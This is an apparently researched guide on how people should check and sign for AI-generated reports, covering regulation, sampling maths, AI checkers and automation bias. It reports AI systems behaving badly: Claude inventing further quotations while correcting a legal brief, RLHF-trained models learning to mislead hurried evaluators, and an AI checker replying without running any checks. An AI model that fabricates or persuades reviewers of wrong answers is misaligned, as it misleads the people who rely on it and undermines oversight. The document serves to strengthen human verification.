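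The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can take action against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. So if a bank's AI system wrongly turns down a group of applicants, the head of lending isn't personally liable just because it happened in lending. The regulator has to show that the manager failed to do something they should reasonably have done, such as looking at test results before approving the system or responding to a rise in complaints.

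Members of Parliament wanted to know what "reasonable" means for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the regulators' approach "wait-and-see" and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on the accountability and assurance it expects. The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice, and published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026).

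The FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and responsible for its risks from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They needn't be experts in every technical detail, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. The FCA expects them to seek information and expertise when they don't know enough themselves, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would oversee them, and staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged.

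This gives managers a better idea of what the FCA wants, but not the level of assurance that the committee asked about. A head of lending still can't look up how many test cases are enough, or how often to repeat the tests after a supplier changes the model. The FCA can reasonably reply that the right answer for a chatbot that gives out branch opening times would make no sense for a system that sets mortgage rates. But this flexibility means a manager may learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

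Access is the test that a senior manager is most likely to fail. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of firms' use of AI on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the detailed findings, based on 105 full responses. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and for those systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Vendor assurance may be honest and well founded, but the vendor wants to keep the contract, and an executive who has no other evidence is passing on the vendor's certification.

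Adding a more junior human reviewer doesn't necessarily help the executive either. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that firms can rely too heavily on manual review and take false comfort from it while problems with the model remain.

An AI system can also cross the boundaries between executives' areas. A chatbot that discusses mortgages might involve the heads of lending, technology and compliance, and each can sincerely believe that one of the others approved the test results. A firm can avoid this by writing down which of them decides whether to switch the chatbot off. The first reforms to the regime, in effect from 24 April 2026, include more time for firms to apply for approval of a new senior manager (FCA, 2026). Broader changes to the senior roles may follow if Parliament changes the law.

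### The EU's rule for deployers

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act falls between these approaches. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, when the Act classes the system as high-risk. They must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't specify whether those people should be specialists or managers, and it doesn't require them to sign the system's output.

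The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a deployer can use Article 26(2) as a guide to choosing a signer but is not legally bound by it.

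The article names competence and authority, and a regulator could read "support" as covering access to records and enough time. It less clearly covers freedom from pressure. A recruitment firm could train an employee to oversee its CV-sorting system, give her written authority to reject its rankings, and set a target of 300 candidates a day, which leaves her about a minute and a half for each. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as necessary support.

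The Act also differs from the UK regime in who pays. Its fines for breaching deployers' duties fall on the deployer, not on the employee it assigned, and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. That seems right for an employee with a quota, but it gives the executive who set the quota no personal incentive to comply.

### One signer or a chain

If nobody passes all five tests for a whole document, an organisation can have juniors certify to a senior the parts they know. The senior then signs for the whole. Large US companies often do this to support their officers' certifications under section 302, with division managers signing for their own figures.

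A chain of signers can bring together knowledge that no single signer has. In the council's case, a finance officer could certify the payments, a surveyor could certify the repair times after comparing a sample with the contractor's job records, and the official could certify the complaints. Each would have a part small enough to check, and the director who signs at the top of the chain would know whom to ask about each part. Judge Allatt's order in the Elden case similarly required each contributor to list the items they had checked.

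But each person in the chain may also check less because of the others. Suppose one careful checker catches 80% of the errors in an AI-drafted report and misses 20%. A second checker, equally careful but with different blind spots, would catch 80% of the remainder, leaving 4%. But suppose the junior checks less carefully because the senior will look at the report later, and the senior does the same because the junior has already signed. If each catches only half of the errors that reach them, 25% get through, more than if the council had relied on one careful checker.

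The gap can be hard for people higher up to see because every signer's statement may be true. The junior certifies that she knows of no errors. The manager certifies the same, based on what his staff told him, and the director relies on the manager. The report reaches the committee with three signatures, though possibly nobody has opened the contractor's records.

The signers in a chain can also miss errors in how their parts fit together. The surveyor might correctly certify that the contractor finished the average repair in four days, counting from when it logged the job, and the finance officer might correctly certify that the council paid the bonus due for a four-day average. But if the contract counts from the tenant's first call, the bonus is wrong.

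So besides collecting signatures, the senior signer should confirm that every part has a signer and that the parts use the same definitions. They should also recheck a few items from each part against the original records, without telling the juniors in advance which ones. The juniors' certifications should say what they checked and stay attached to the document, so that readers can see where the knowledge came from. One person should still answer for the whole, much as the Civil Justice Council wants a specific lawyer to take responsibility for each advocacy document. Otherwise the junior who certified the figures and the senior who approved them can blame each other for errors.

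Engineer A's mentor had been an informal link of this kind. When the mentor retired, nobody took over the review, and Engineer A kept sealing documents. An organisation that depends on a chain should check what happens to it when somebody leaves.

### Whether a name improves the work

Much of the case for choosing a signer carefully assumes that people work better when their name is on the result. A famous study of signatures has been discredited. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, 2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in rather than after. One of its experiments used mileage figures from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated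 the mileage data, and the journal *PNAS* retracted the study. Moving the signature box to the top of a form is easy, but there is no good reason to expect it to make anyone more honest.

Research on auditors is more useful, because some countries changed their rules on naming the partner in charge of an audit. The UK has required the partner to sign the audit report in their own name, on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies' accounts before and after the change, and compared the trend with that of companies abroad.

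The researchers couldn't count the errors auditors missed, so they used indirect measures. One was abnormal accruals, the part of the gap between a company's profit and its cash flow that its circumstances don't explain, which can be a sign of manipulation. Abnormal accruals fell after the change, and companies became less likely to narrowly meet an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts, and share prices tracked reported earnings more closely. Audit fees also rose. These results are consistent with partners taking more care and clients paying more for it.

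In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner since early 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham et al., 2019) compared companies affected by the rule with several control groups, to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time. It found little evidence that naming partners improved audit quality in the short period available for study.

A difference between the two rules could explain this. A UK partner signs the report itself. A US firm names the partner on a separate form that it files with the audit regulator, and the report can still go out with only the firm's signature. Signing a report may make partners more careful than appearing in a database does. US partners may also have had less room to improve, since a regulator had already been inspecting their audits for more than a decade.

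The financial crisis may also explain these results. The UK requirement arrived as the crisis was getting worse, when auditors had good reason to be stricter with their clients whether or not they signed personally. Comparing UK companies with foreign ones removes some of this problem, but the crisis didn't affect every country in the same way. The two studies can't settle which explanation is right, so they suggest that a personal signature might help but don't show that it reliably does.

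They also concern people who would pass most of the five tests. An audit partner is a qualified accountant, can demand the client's records and can refuse to give a clean opinion. A partner worried about their reputation can order more audit work, which may partly explain why UK fees rose. A council official who has one afternoon and no access to the contractor's job records may worry just as much but has no way to act on it.

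## Checking figures and reports before signing

Suppose the director of housing gives the council official the contractor's job records and a week to use them. The official's next report contains 400 figures that an AI system calculated from those records, such as the number of boilers replaced in each district and the average repair time. Four of them are wrong, but she doesn't know that. Checking each figure takes her about six minutes, so checking all 400 would take her whole 40-hour week.

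Three of the errors have the same cause. The contract measures repair times in calendar days, but one depot records them in working days, and the AI system treated all the depots alike. This made the depot's average repair time too short, which lowered the city-wide average and so inflated the contractor's bonus for fast repairs. The fourth error is a plumbing bill with two digits swapped.

### The order of work

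The official should list the report's claims before she checks any of them. A claim is anything a reader might rely on, so her list includes the 400 figures, the citations, and conclusions such as "damp repairs are getting slower". People who check as they read tend to check only what looks odd, and a language model's mistakes often look normal.

She should then rank the claims by the harm an error would do. The council will pay the bonus once the committee accepts the report, and may struggle to get an overpayment back. An error of two boilers in one district probably won't change what anyone does. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), a blog post for internal auditors, similarly recommends a quick check for low-stakes internal work, such as a summary of a team discussion, and a careful hands-on check for anything that feeds into a key decision. Suppose 40 of the official's figures could change what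 the committee does.

Next, she checks each claim in a way that could expose an error in it and writes down the result. If she finds an error, she corrects it and rechecks anything the correction affects. Correcting the depot's average changes the city-wide average and the bonus, and perhaps a sentence in the summary congratulating the contractor on its speed.

People can easily skip rechecking a corrected draft because the work already feels finished. In 2026 a lawyer in a Louisiana federal case used Anthropic's language model Claude to write a brief. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer left Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. According to the sanctions order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Claude had invented more material. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and, as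 AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reports, sent him on a three-hour course.

The clerk's check had worked, but it covered only the draft the clerk saw. A model asked to fix one quotation may rewrite the paragraph around it, including parts that were right, so making corrections by hand is safer. A signer who lets a model make them should compare the two versions with software that marks every difference, and check each changed passage as if it were new. The Louisiana lawyer now has "a human with a law degree" check every citation and quotation before he files anything.

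### Matching the check to the claim

To check a citation, the signer has to open the source. A catalogue search would have exposed the invented book in the Deloitte report, but not the false summaries of real cases in Elden's skeleton argument.

In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Judge Edwards (2026) listed the misquotations in the Louisiana brief, some of which were close to the original wording. The brief quoted one real decision on "the policy" behind a rule of evidence where the decision has "purpose", and another on a "tortfeasor" where it has "defendant". These changes may not matter much to the argument, but nobody could have noticed them without checking the judgments. Another of the brief's citations was to a page about sanctions.

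The source also has to be independent of the AI's output, which is occasionally hard to ensure. In 2023 a New York judge attached an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order sanctioning the lawyers who had cited it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, took in the full text of the fake case from the order, so for a few days a careful lawyer could have looked up *Varghese* and found it. The databases removed the text and now put warnings on such decisions.

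The signer should check a figure by recomputing it from the raw data with a spreadsheet or calculator. If the official only applied the contract's bonus formula to the city-wide average on page 3, she would get exactly the bonus on page 9. She would confirm the arithmetic but miss the error, because both figures depend on the depot's working days. To find the error, she has to go back to the job sheets, which give the dates when the tenant called and the contractor finished.

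If an AI system wrote code to produce the figures, she can test the code on cases with known answers. She could pick one job from each depot that began on a Friday and ended the following Monday, three calendar days later. If the code returns three for eleven depots and one for the twelfth, she has found the cause of three errors faster than she could have checked a page of figures. She should also test awkward cases, such as a cancelled job or a repair that ran over the new year.

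An interpretation can't be checked against a single source, so the best check is usually to have a second specialist answer the same question from the same evidence without seeing the AI's answer. A surveyor who first reads "damp repairs are getting slower" may look for reasons to agree, because people often defer to a machine's output (automation bias). A surveyor who gets only the records and the question might conclude that the repairs are no slower but that the contractor has started taking on harder cases. If the surveyor and the AI disagree, the official still doesn't know which is right, but she should present the conclusion as an opinion. If they agree, she has some support for the conclusion, though both could be wrong if the records are.

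Asking the same AI system again is a much weaker test. If its answer changes each time, the signer knows it is unreliable, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods measure the state of the model and not whether it is right. A model that learned an error in training can repeat it in every sample. Some claims, such as forecasts, may have no adequate check before the signature is due, and a signer has to handle those differently.

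### What a random sample can show

The official could check 60 figures chosen at random, which would take six hours instead of 40. For this sample to miss all four errors, each of the four must be among the 340 figures she leaves out. The chance of that is 340/400 for the first error. If she leaves that one out, 339 of the other 399 figures are also left out, so the chance for the second is 339/399, and so on:

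> 340/400 × 339/399 × 338/398 × 337/397 ≈ 0.52

She therefore has about a 48% chance of including at least one wrong figure. In general, if a report has N figures and k are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one error is

> 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. She would need to check 211 figures to raise the chance to 95%.

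| Figures checked | Hours | Chance of including at least one of the four errors | Chance of including all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 211 | 21 | 95% | 8% |
| 400 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

As the last column shows, sampling is a poor way to remove errors. Even after 21 hours of checking, the report will almost certainly still contain at least one. A sample is more useful for deciding whether the rest needs a full check. If one of the first 60 figures is wrong, she has good reason to tell the director that the report won't be ready by Friday.

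Suppose the signer checks 60 randomly chosen figures and finds no errors. Some of the figures she didn't check could still be wrong. If a fraction p of all the figures is wrong, the chance that all 60 are correct is roughly (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/60. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n random checks with no errors, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

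For the official, the limit is 3/60, or 5%, which is 20 of the 400 figures. (The exact limit is 18, because her sample is a sizeable part of the report.) She can honestly say that she found no errors in 60 randomly chosen figures and that more than about 20 errors in the whole report are unlikely. She cannot say that the report has no errors, or even that it probably has none, because if it had four, a sample of 60 would still miss them all slightly more than half the time.

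These calculations assume that she recognises every error in her sample. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 48% to about 27%, and the limit from the rule of three doubles to 10%, or 40 figures. Even if she checked all 400 figures, she would miss two of the four errors on average. Her recognition rate depends heavily on how she checks. Someone who recalculates the bonus from the report's own average will miss that error every time, however alert they are. An organisation can estimate the rate by deliberately planting mistakes, known as seeded errors.

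### When random sampling misleads

A random sample gives every figure the same chance of being checked, but the committee will care about some figures more than others. A sample of 60 has only a 15% chance of including the bonus, and the official would have to check 380 figures to raise that to 95%. So she should check all 40 of the figures that matter most, which takes four hours, and then draw a random sample of 60 from the rest.

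That works well in this example. She recalculates the bonus from the job sheets, finds that it is too large, and traces the mistake through the city-wide average to the depot. After about four hours, she has removed three of the four errors. The sample she checks next has only a one in six chance of including the plumbing bill with the swapped digits. She may well sign without finding them, but that error does less harm than the incorrect bonus would have, and her certification can state which figures she checked.

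When errors share a cause, a larger sample is not enough. The 48% holds whether or not the errors are related, as long as she picks each figure at random. But people often check whole tables because it is quicker. If the report has 40 tables of ten figures and all four errors are in one table, someone who checks six whole tables has only a 15% chance of including that table. The signer may also correct the error she finds and miss others with the same cause. After finding any error, she should ask what caused it and check everything else that the cause could have affected.

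The same mistake can also affect the source the official checks against. If someone gave the AI system last year's job records by mistake, and she checks against the same file, all 400 figures will match even though they are for the wrong year. Before checking any of them, she should confirm that she has the right file, for instance by comparing its date range, number of jobs and total cost with the council's ledger.

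Checking a sample of a report's contents cannot reveal what the report leaves out. If the records from one depot never reached the AI system, the report could contain 400 correct calculations and still mislead the committee. To find omissions, the official has to check the report against other sources. She could take the list of depots from the contract and confirm that each one appears. She could also pick 30 calls from the tenants' phone log and see whether each led to a job that the report counts. Someone checking a legal brief could search for decisions that go against its argument, and someone checking a technical report could ask a specialist what it ought to cover before the specialist reads it.

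### A second AI as the checker

Another AI system could check all 400 figures in less time than the official needs to check ten, and recent tests suggest that AI checkers catch many errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to AI reviewers. One was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which checks a typical astrophysics paper in about 24 minutes, for $2.41.

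Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, had the best result for numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, catching 91% of them when given detailed instructions. When told only to write a referee's report, it caught 42% with the same tools. The researchers found that without the detailed instructions, it had read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. A signer who asks an AI system to "check this report" may also get a reply based only on reading it.

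If the system caught each error independently 91% of the time, it would catch all four of the official's errors about two times in three. That estimate is probably too optimistic for her report. The numerical errors in the experiment were inconsistencies that a reader can find within the paper, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The working-days error is consistent throughout her report, so an AI system would also need the job records to have any chance of finding it.

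Citation errors were harder to catch. Skepthical caught 47% of those planted in astrophysics papers, and no other system in the main comparison caught more than 27%. Skepthical is designed to always download and read cited papers, which Claude Code could have done but never did. Several systems did much better on machine learning papers, including some that could not open any sources, apparently because they had learned the literature in training. A signer can't tell from the result whether the checker read a source or relied on its training, so she should require it to quote the passage that supports each claim.

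Zubeldia and colleagues found that when Skepthical's citation and numerical checks missed something, it was usually because the system had never selected the claim for checking. The official can avoid this by giving the checker her own list of claims and requiring a result for each one.

Mistakes flagged by an AI checker are usually worth following up. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a checker on published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of 60 papers. But the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on errors deliberately inserted into papers' findings, results and conclusions, and the best system, which was built on a small model, caught only 27%. Some of the errors it appeared to miss were in its working log but not in its final review, so it's worth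 asking for the log.

These experiments used research papers and artificial errors, and newer models may do better. Whether a second AI system makes the same mistakes as the one it is checking is a separate problem, and better models don't necessarily solve it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. They estimated how many independent judges a group was worth with the formula

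> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten small, openly available judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right over 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

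Hom sometimes runs the same task in several AI tools and compares the answers. This is a good way to find claims that need attention, since at least one tool must be wrong where they contradict each other. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors may be correlated. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on fewer than 1% of items. At a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nearly 5%, so when the first model makes a mistake, the second agrees with it about 60% of the time.

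It isn't clear how much it helps to buy the second system from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models. Both studies found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so a signer who chooses the most accurate checker may get one that repeats the first system's mistakes. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model built to make the same judgments.

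A second checker that uses a different method looks more promising. On numerical and citation errors in astrophysics, the errors caught by Skepthical and the fully instructed Claude Code overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. Skepthical read the cited papers and ran a fixed set of arithmetic tests, while Claude Code wrote its own calculations. The judges in the other experiments all read the same material and gave an opinion, so it is less surprising that they made the same mistakes. The tasks differed, so this comparison should not carry too much weight, but it fits the general point about verification. A second AI system adds more by recalculating the bonus from the job sheets than by giving another opinion on the report.

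The official should therefore run an AI checker over all 400 figures, follow up on what it flags, and still check the 40 most important herself. The checker might well catch the plumbing bill that her sample would probably miss. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court filings with AI-invented material, is testing an AI tool to find such errors before lawyers file them. He told AFP he could not guarantee that the tool itself would make no mistakes.

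### The verification record

Signers should record each check as they make it. *Reasonable Control* (2026), a Legal 500 article about architects, proposes a record with five parts: what the AI contributed, the test, the source, the person who did the check and the result. In the article's hypothetical example, a sealed set of building plans cites a fire-resistance rule that doesn't exist in the applicable edition of the code. The AI system had merged the base building code with another jurisdiction's amendment, and nobody had the job of looking up the rule. A blank source field beside the citation would have shown the architect, before she sealed the plans, that it hadn't been checked.

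The official's record could be quite short:

| Claim and AI's contribution | Check and source | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, city-wide average and one depot's average, all calculated by AI | Recalculated from the dates on the job sheets | Official, 3 March | All three wrong because the depot uses working days. Corrected, then rechecked with the summary |
| 38 other figures that affect the committee's decisions, calculated by AI | Recalculated from the job sheets | Official, 3–4 March | All match |
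| 60 figures drawn at random from the rest, calculated by AI | Recalculated from the job sheets; list of figures attached | Official, 4 March | All match |
| 299 remaining figures, calculated by AI | AI checker only; log attached | Nobody | Two flags, both false alarms on inspection |
| "Damp repairs are getting slower", drafted by AI | Surveyor answered the question from the records without seeing the draft | Surveyor, 5 March | Surveyor thought the contractor was taking harder cases. Reworded as an opinion |

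She should also keep the version of the report she checked, so that anyone can see whether it changed before she signed. The file should include the name and version of each AI tool, its instructions and the data she gave it. She should keep a record of the errors she corrected, because whoever writes next year's report will need to know about the depot that counts in working days.

As The Legal 500 points out, a missing record doesn't prove that nobody did the check, but it leaves the firm relying on people's memories. A complete record also lets another person repeat the checks, and the official can attach it to her certification. Without the row for the 299 figures that nobody checked by hand, the committee would reasonably assume that she had checked them all. She may still be tempted to leave it out, because it makes the rest of her work look less thorough.

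## When the signer cannot check the output

The council official could have checked the last 299 figures in her report by hand with about thirty more hours. Some outputs can't be checked just by spending more time on them. Suppose next year's report adds a forecast of repair costs and a ranking of the council's flats by risk of damp, and the ranking is produced by software whose supplier won't explain how it works. She won't be able to tell whether either is right by rereading it, but the director will still want her signature.

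### Five causes

Five different things can stop a signer from checking, and the remedy for one is often useless for another.

The council may have more output than the official can check. If it extends its complaint-sorting system to every phone call and email, the official will never catch up, however often the director moves the deadline.

Sometimes a signer could check all the output with more time. An official who gets 400 figures on Thursday for a committee meeting on Friday can't check them all, but could with a week's extension.

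A deadline extension is less likely to help when the signer lacks expertise. Suppose the AI draft blames the damp in one block on tenants who keep their windows shut. The official can open every inspection report the draft cites, confirm the quotations, and still not know whether the real cause is the roof. A building surveyor could probably tell from the same reports.

A surveyor would be less help with the ranking of flats, because nobody outside the supplier knows whether the software used last winter's humidity readings or the age of the building, or how much weight it gave to each. The surveyor would have to get the supplier's records, or ignore the ranking and inspect the flats.

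Nobody can know whether the forecast of repair costs is right until the year is over. Better records and cleverer people may improve it, but they can't confirm it before she signs.

An easy way to find out why a signer can't check an output is to ask whether more staff, a later deadline, a specialist or a missing file would solve the problem. If none of them would, nobody knows the right answer yet. Several causes can apply at once. A partner signing for Deloitte's analysis of the welfare system's code would have needed both a record of what the approved tool had done and people who understood the software as well as the law.

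Managers often skip this step and instead ask the signer to read more carefully, which requires nothing of the managers themselves. Experiments on people who review AI output suggest that asking for more care has little effect.

### Reviewers with wrong advice in front of them

In the summer of 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw the model's advice unaltered, and the other half saw advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

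Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in then marked the reasoning. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

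Only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they lost about 23 points on the altered ones. Some may not have read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial was small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that did compare 223 health professionals' performance with and without AI. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and incorrect support lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. The same article reports that people defer to a system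 more as its output gets harder to corroborate, which puts a signer who can't check the output at greater risk of accepting errors. Explanations from the system don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but less than one would hope. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them could see the original image, had the skill to read it, and were free to reject the suggestion.

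A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported this in models trained on human approval, a standard method at the time. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people given a few minutes to judge each answer were more likely to accept the trained models' wrong answers. Those models are now old and developers have since changed their methods, but the risk remains wherever a hurried reviewer's approval counts as success.

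Doctors in real clinics may be less easily led by AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software did hardly better than chance at distinguishing doctors' notes from consultations with and without chatbot support, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies use static written cases. The size of the effect in real clinics is therefore uncertain, though the experiments agree on its direction.

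Directing a reviewer's attention works better than general encouragement. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each piece of advice, averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. However, the three models may make the same mistakes, and a green light on wrong advice could make a doctor less careful. The overall score doesn't show how often that happened.

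### More output than people can read

Software companies have the longest records of what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company met the target in ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90% of the changes as AI-authored.

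The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

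The number of changes with no human review grew faster than their share of the total, because the total also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 were merged or closed with no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

Yet the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. A manager could conclude from these figures that the missing review had never been worth much.

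The figures do provide evidence against a sudden collapse in review. If reviewers had started approving code that visibly broke the product, developers would probably have reversed more of it than they did. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than to start a new feature.

The merge and reversal rates can't show that quality held up. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it may stay high because they have become lenient. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Reversals therefore miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be very hard to maintain. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but all changes rose to 1.8 times theirs, so the share of changes reversed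 fell. The company may also have attached its AI label more often to safer changes. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out that quality suffered. An official who defends last year's housing report because nobody complained is relying on much the same kind of evidence.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey of 239 people, suggests that the pressure is common, since 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined public AI code from 224 organisations, has more mixed results. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the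 analysis was weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most signs of automation, the rate dropped below 30%. But only about half of that group's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so the tools don't explain the whole difference.

The most reliable remedy for excess volume is to produce less. If nobody uses the district-by-district boiler figures, the official can drop them and spend the time on the bonus. An organisation can also plan around how much its reviewers can check. If two people can properly check 60 complaints a day between them, the AI system's output beyond 60 goes out unchecked, and somebody should decide in advance which complaints those will be. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and to decide beforehand which changes may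 skip human review.

When time is the only problem, the director can move the committee meeting or let the official issue the checked sections first. Many organisations create the shortage of time themselves. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for managing teams that use AI, observes that a model can write a 20-page report in seconds but a person needs hours to validate it, and that teams plan only for the writing time. Nobody has tested the framework in the field, but any team can check this observation against its own work by estimating the validation hours before it agrees to a deadline.

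### Research that only specialists could judge

Bara also describes a paradox in which organisations buy AI to relieve their most skilled people, and then need those people to find its mistakes. A council that dismisses its surveyors because the AI writes good damp reports loses the only staff who could judge the reports' quality.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took unusual care to find competent judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing to write a paper of conference standard. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the result.

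The experts rejected both AI papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce every result. A signer who reran that script would have confirmed the numbers but not found the main fault. In one paper, the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the expert who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

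An ordinary reviewer might have missed how bad the papers were. Kirgis and colleagues recall that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So one favourable opinion from a reviewer in roughly the right field gives a signer weaker support than it appears to.

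The agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the experts later named, and in about fifteen rounds they never recommended acceptance. But they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents' papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

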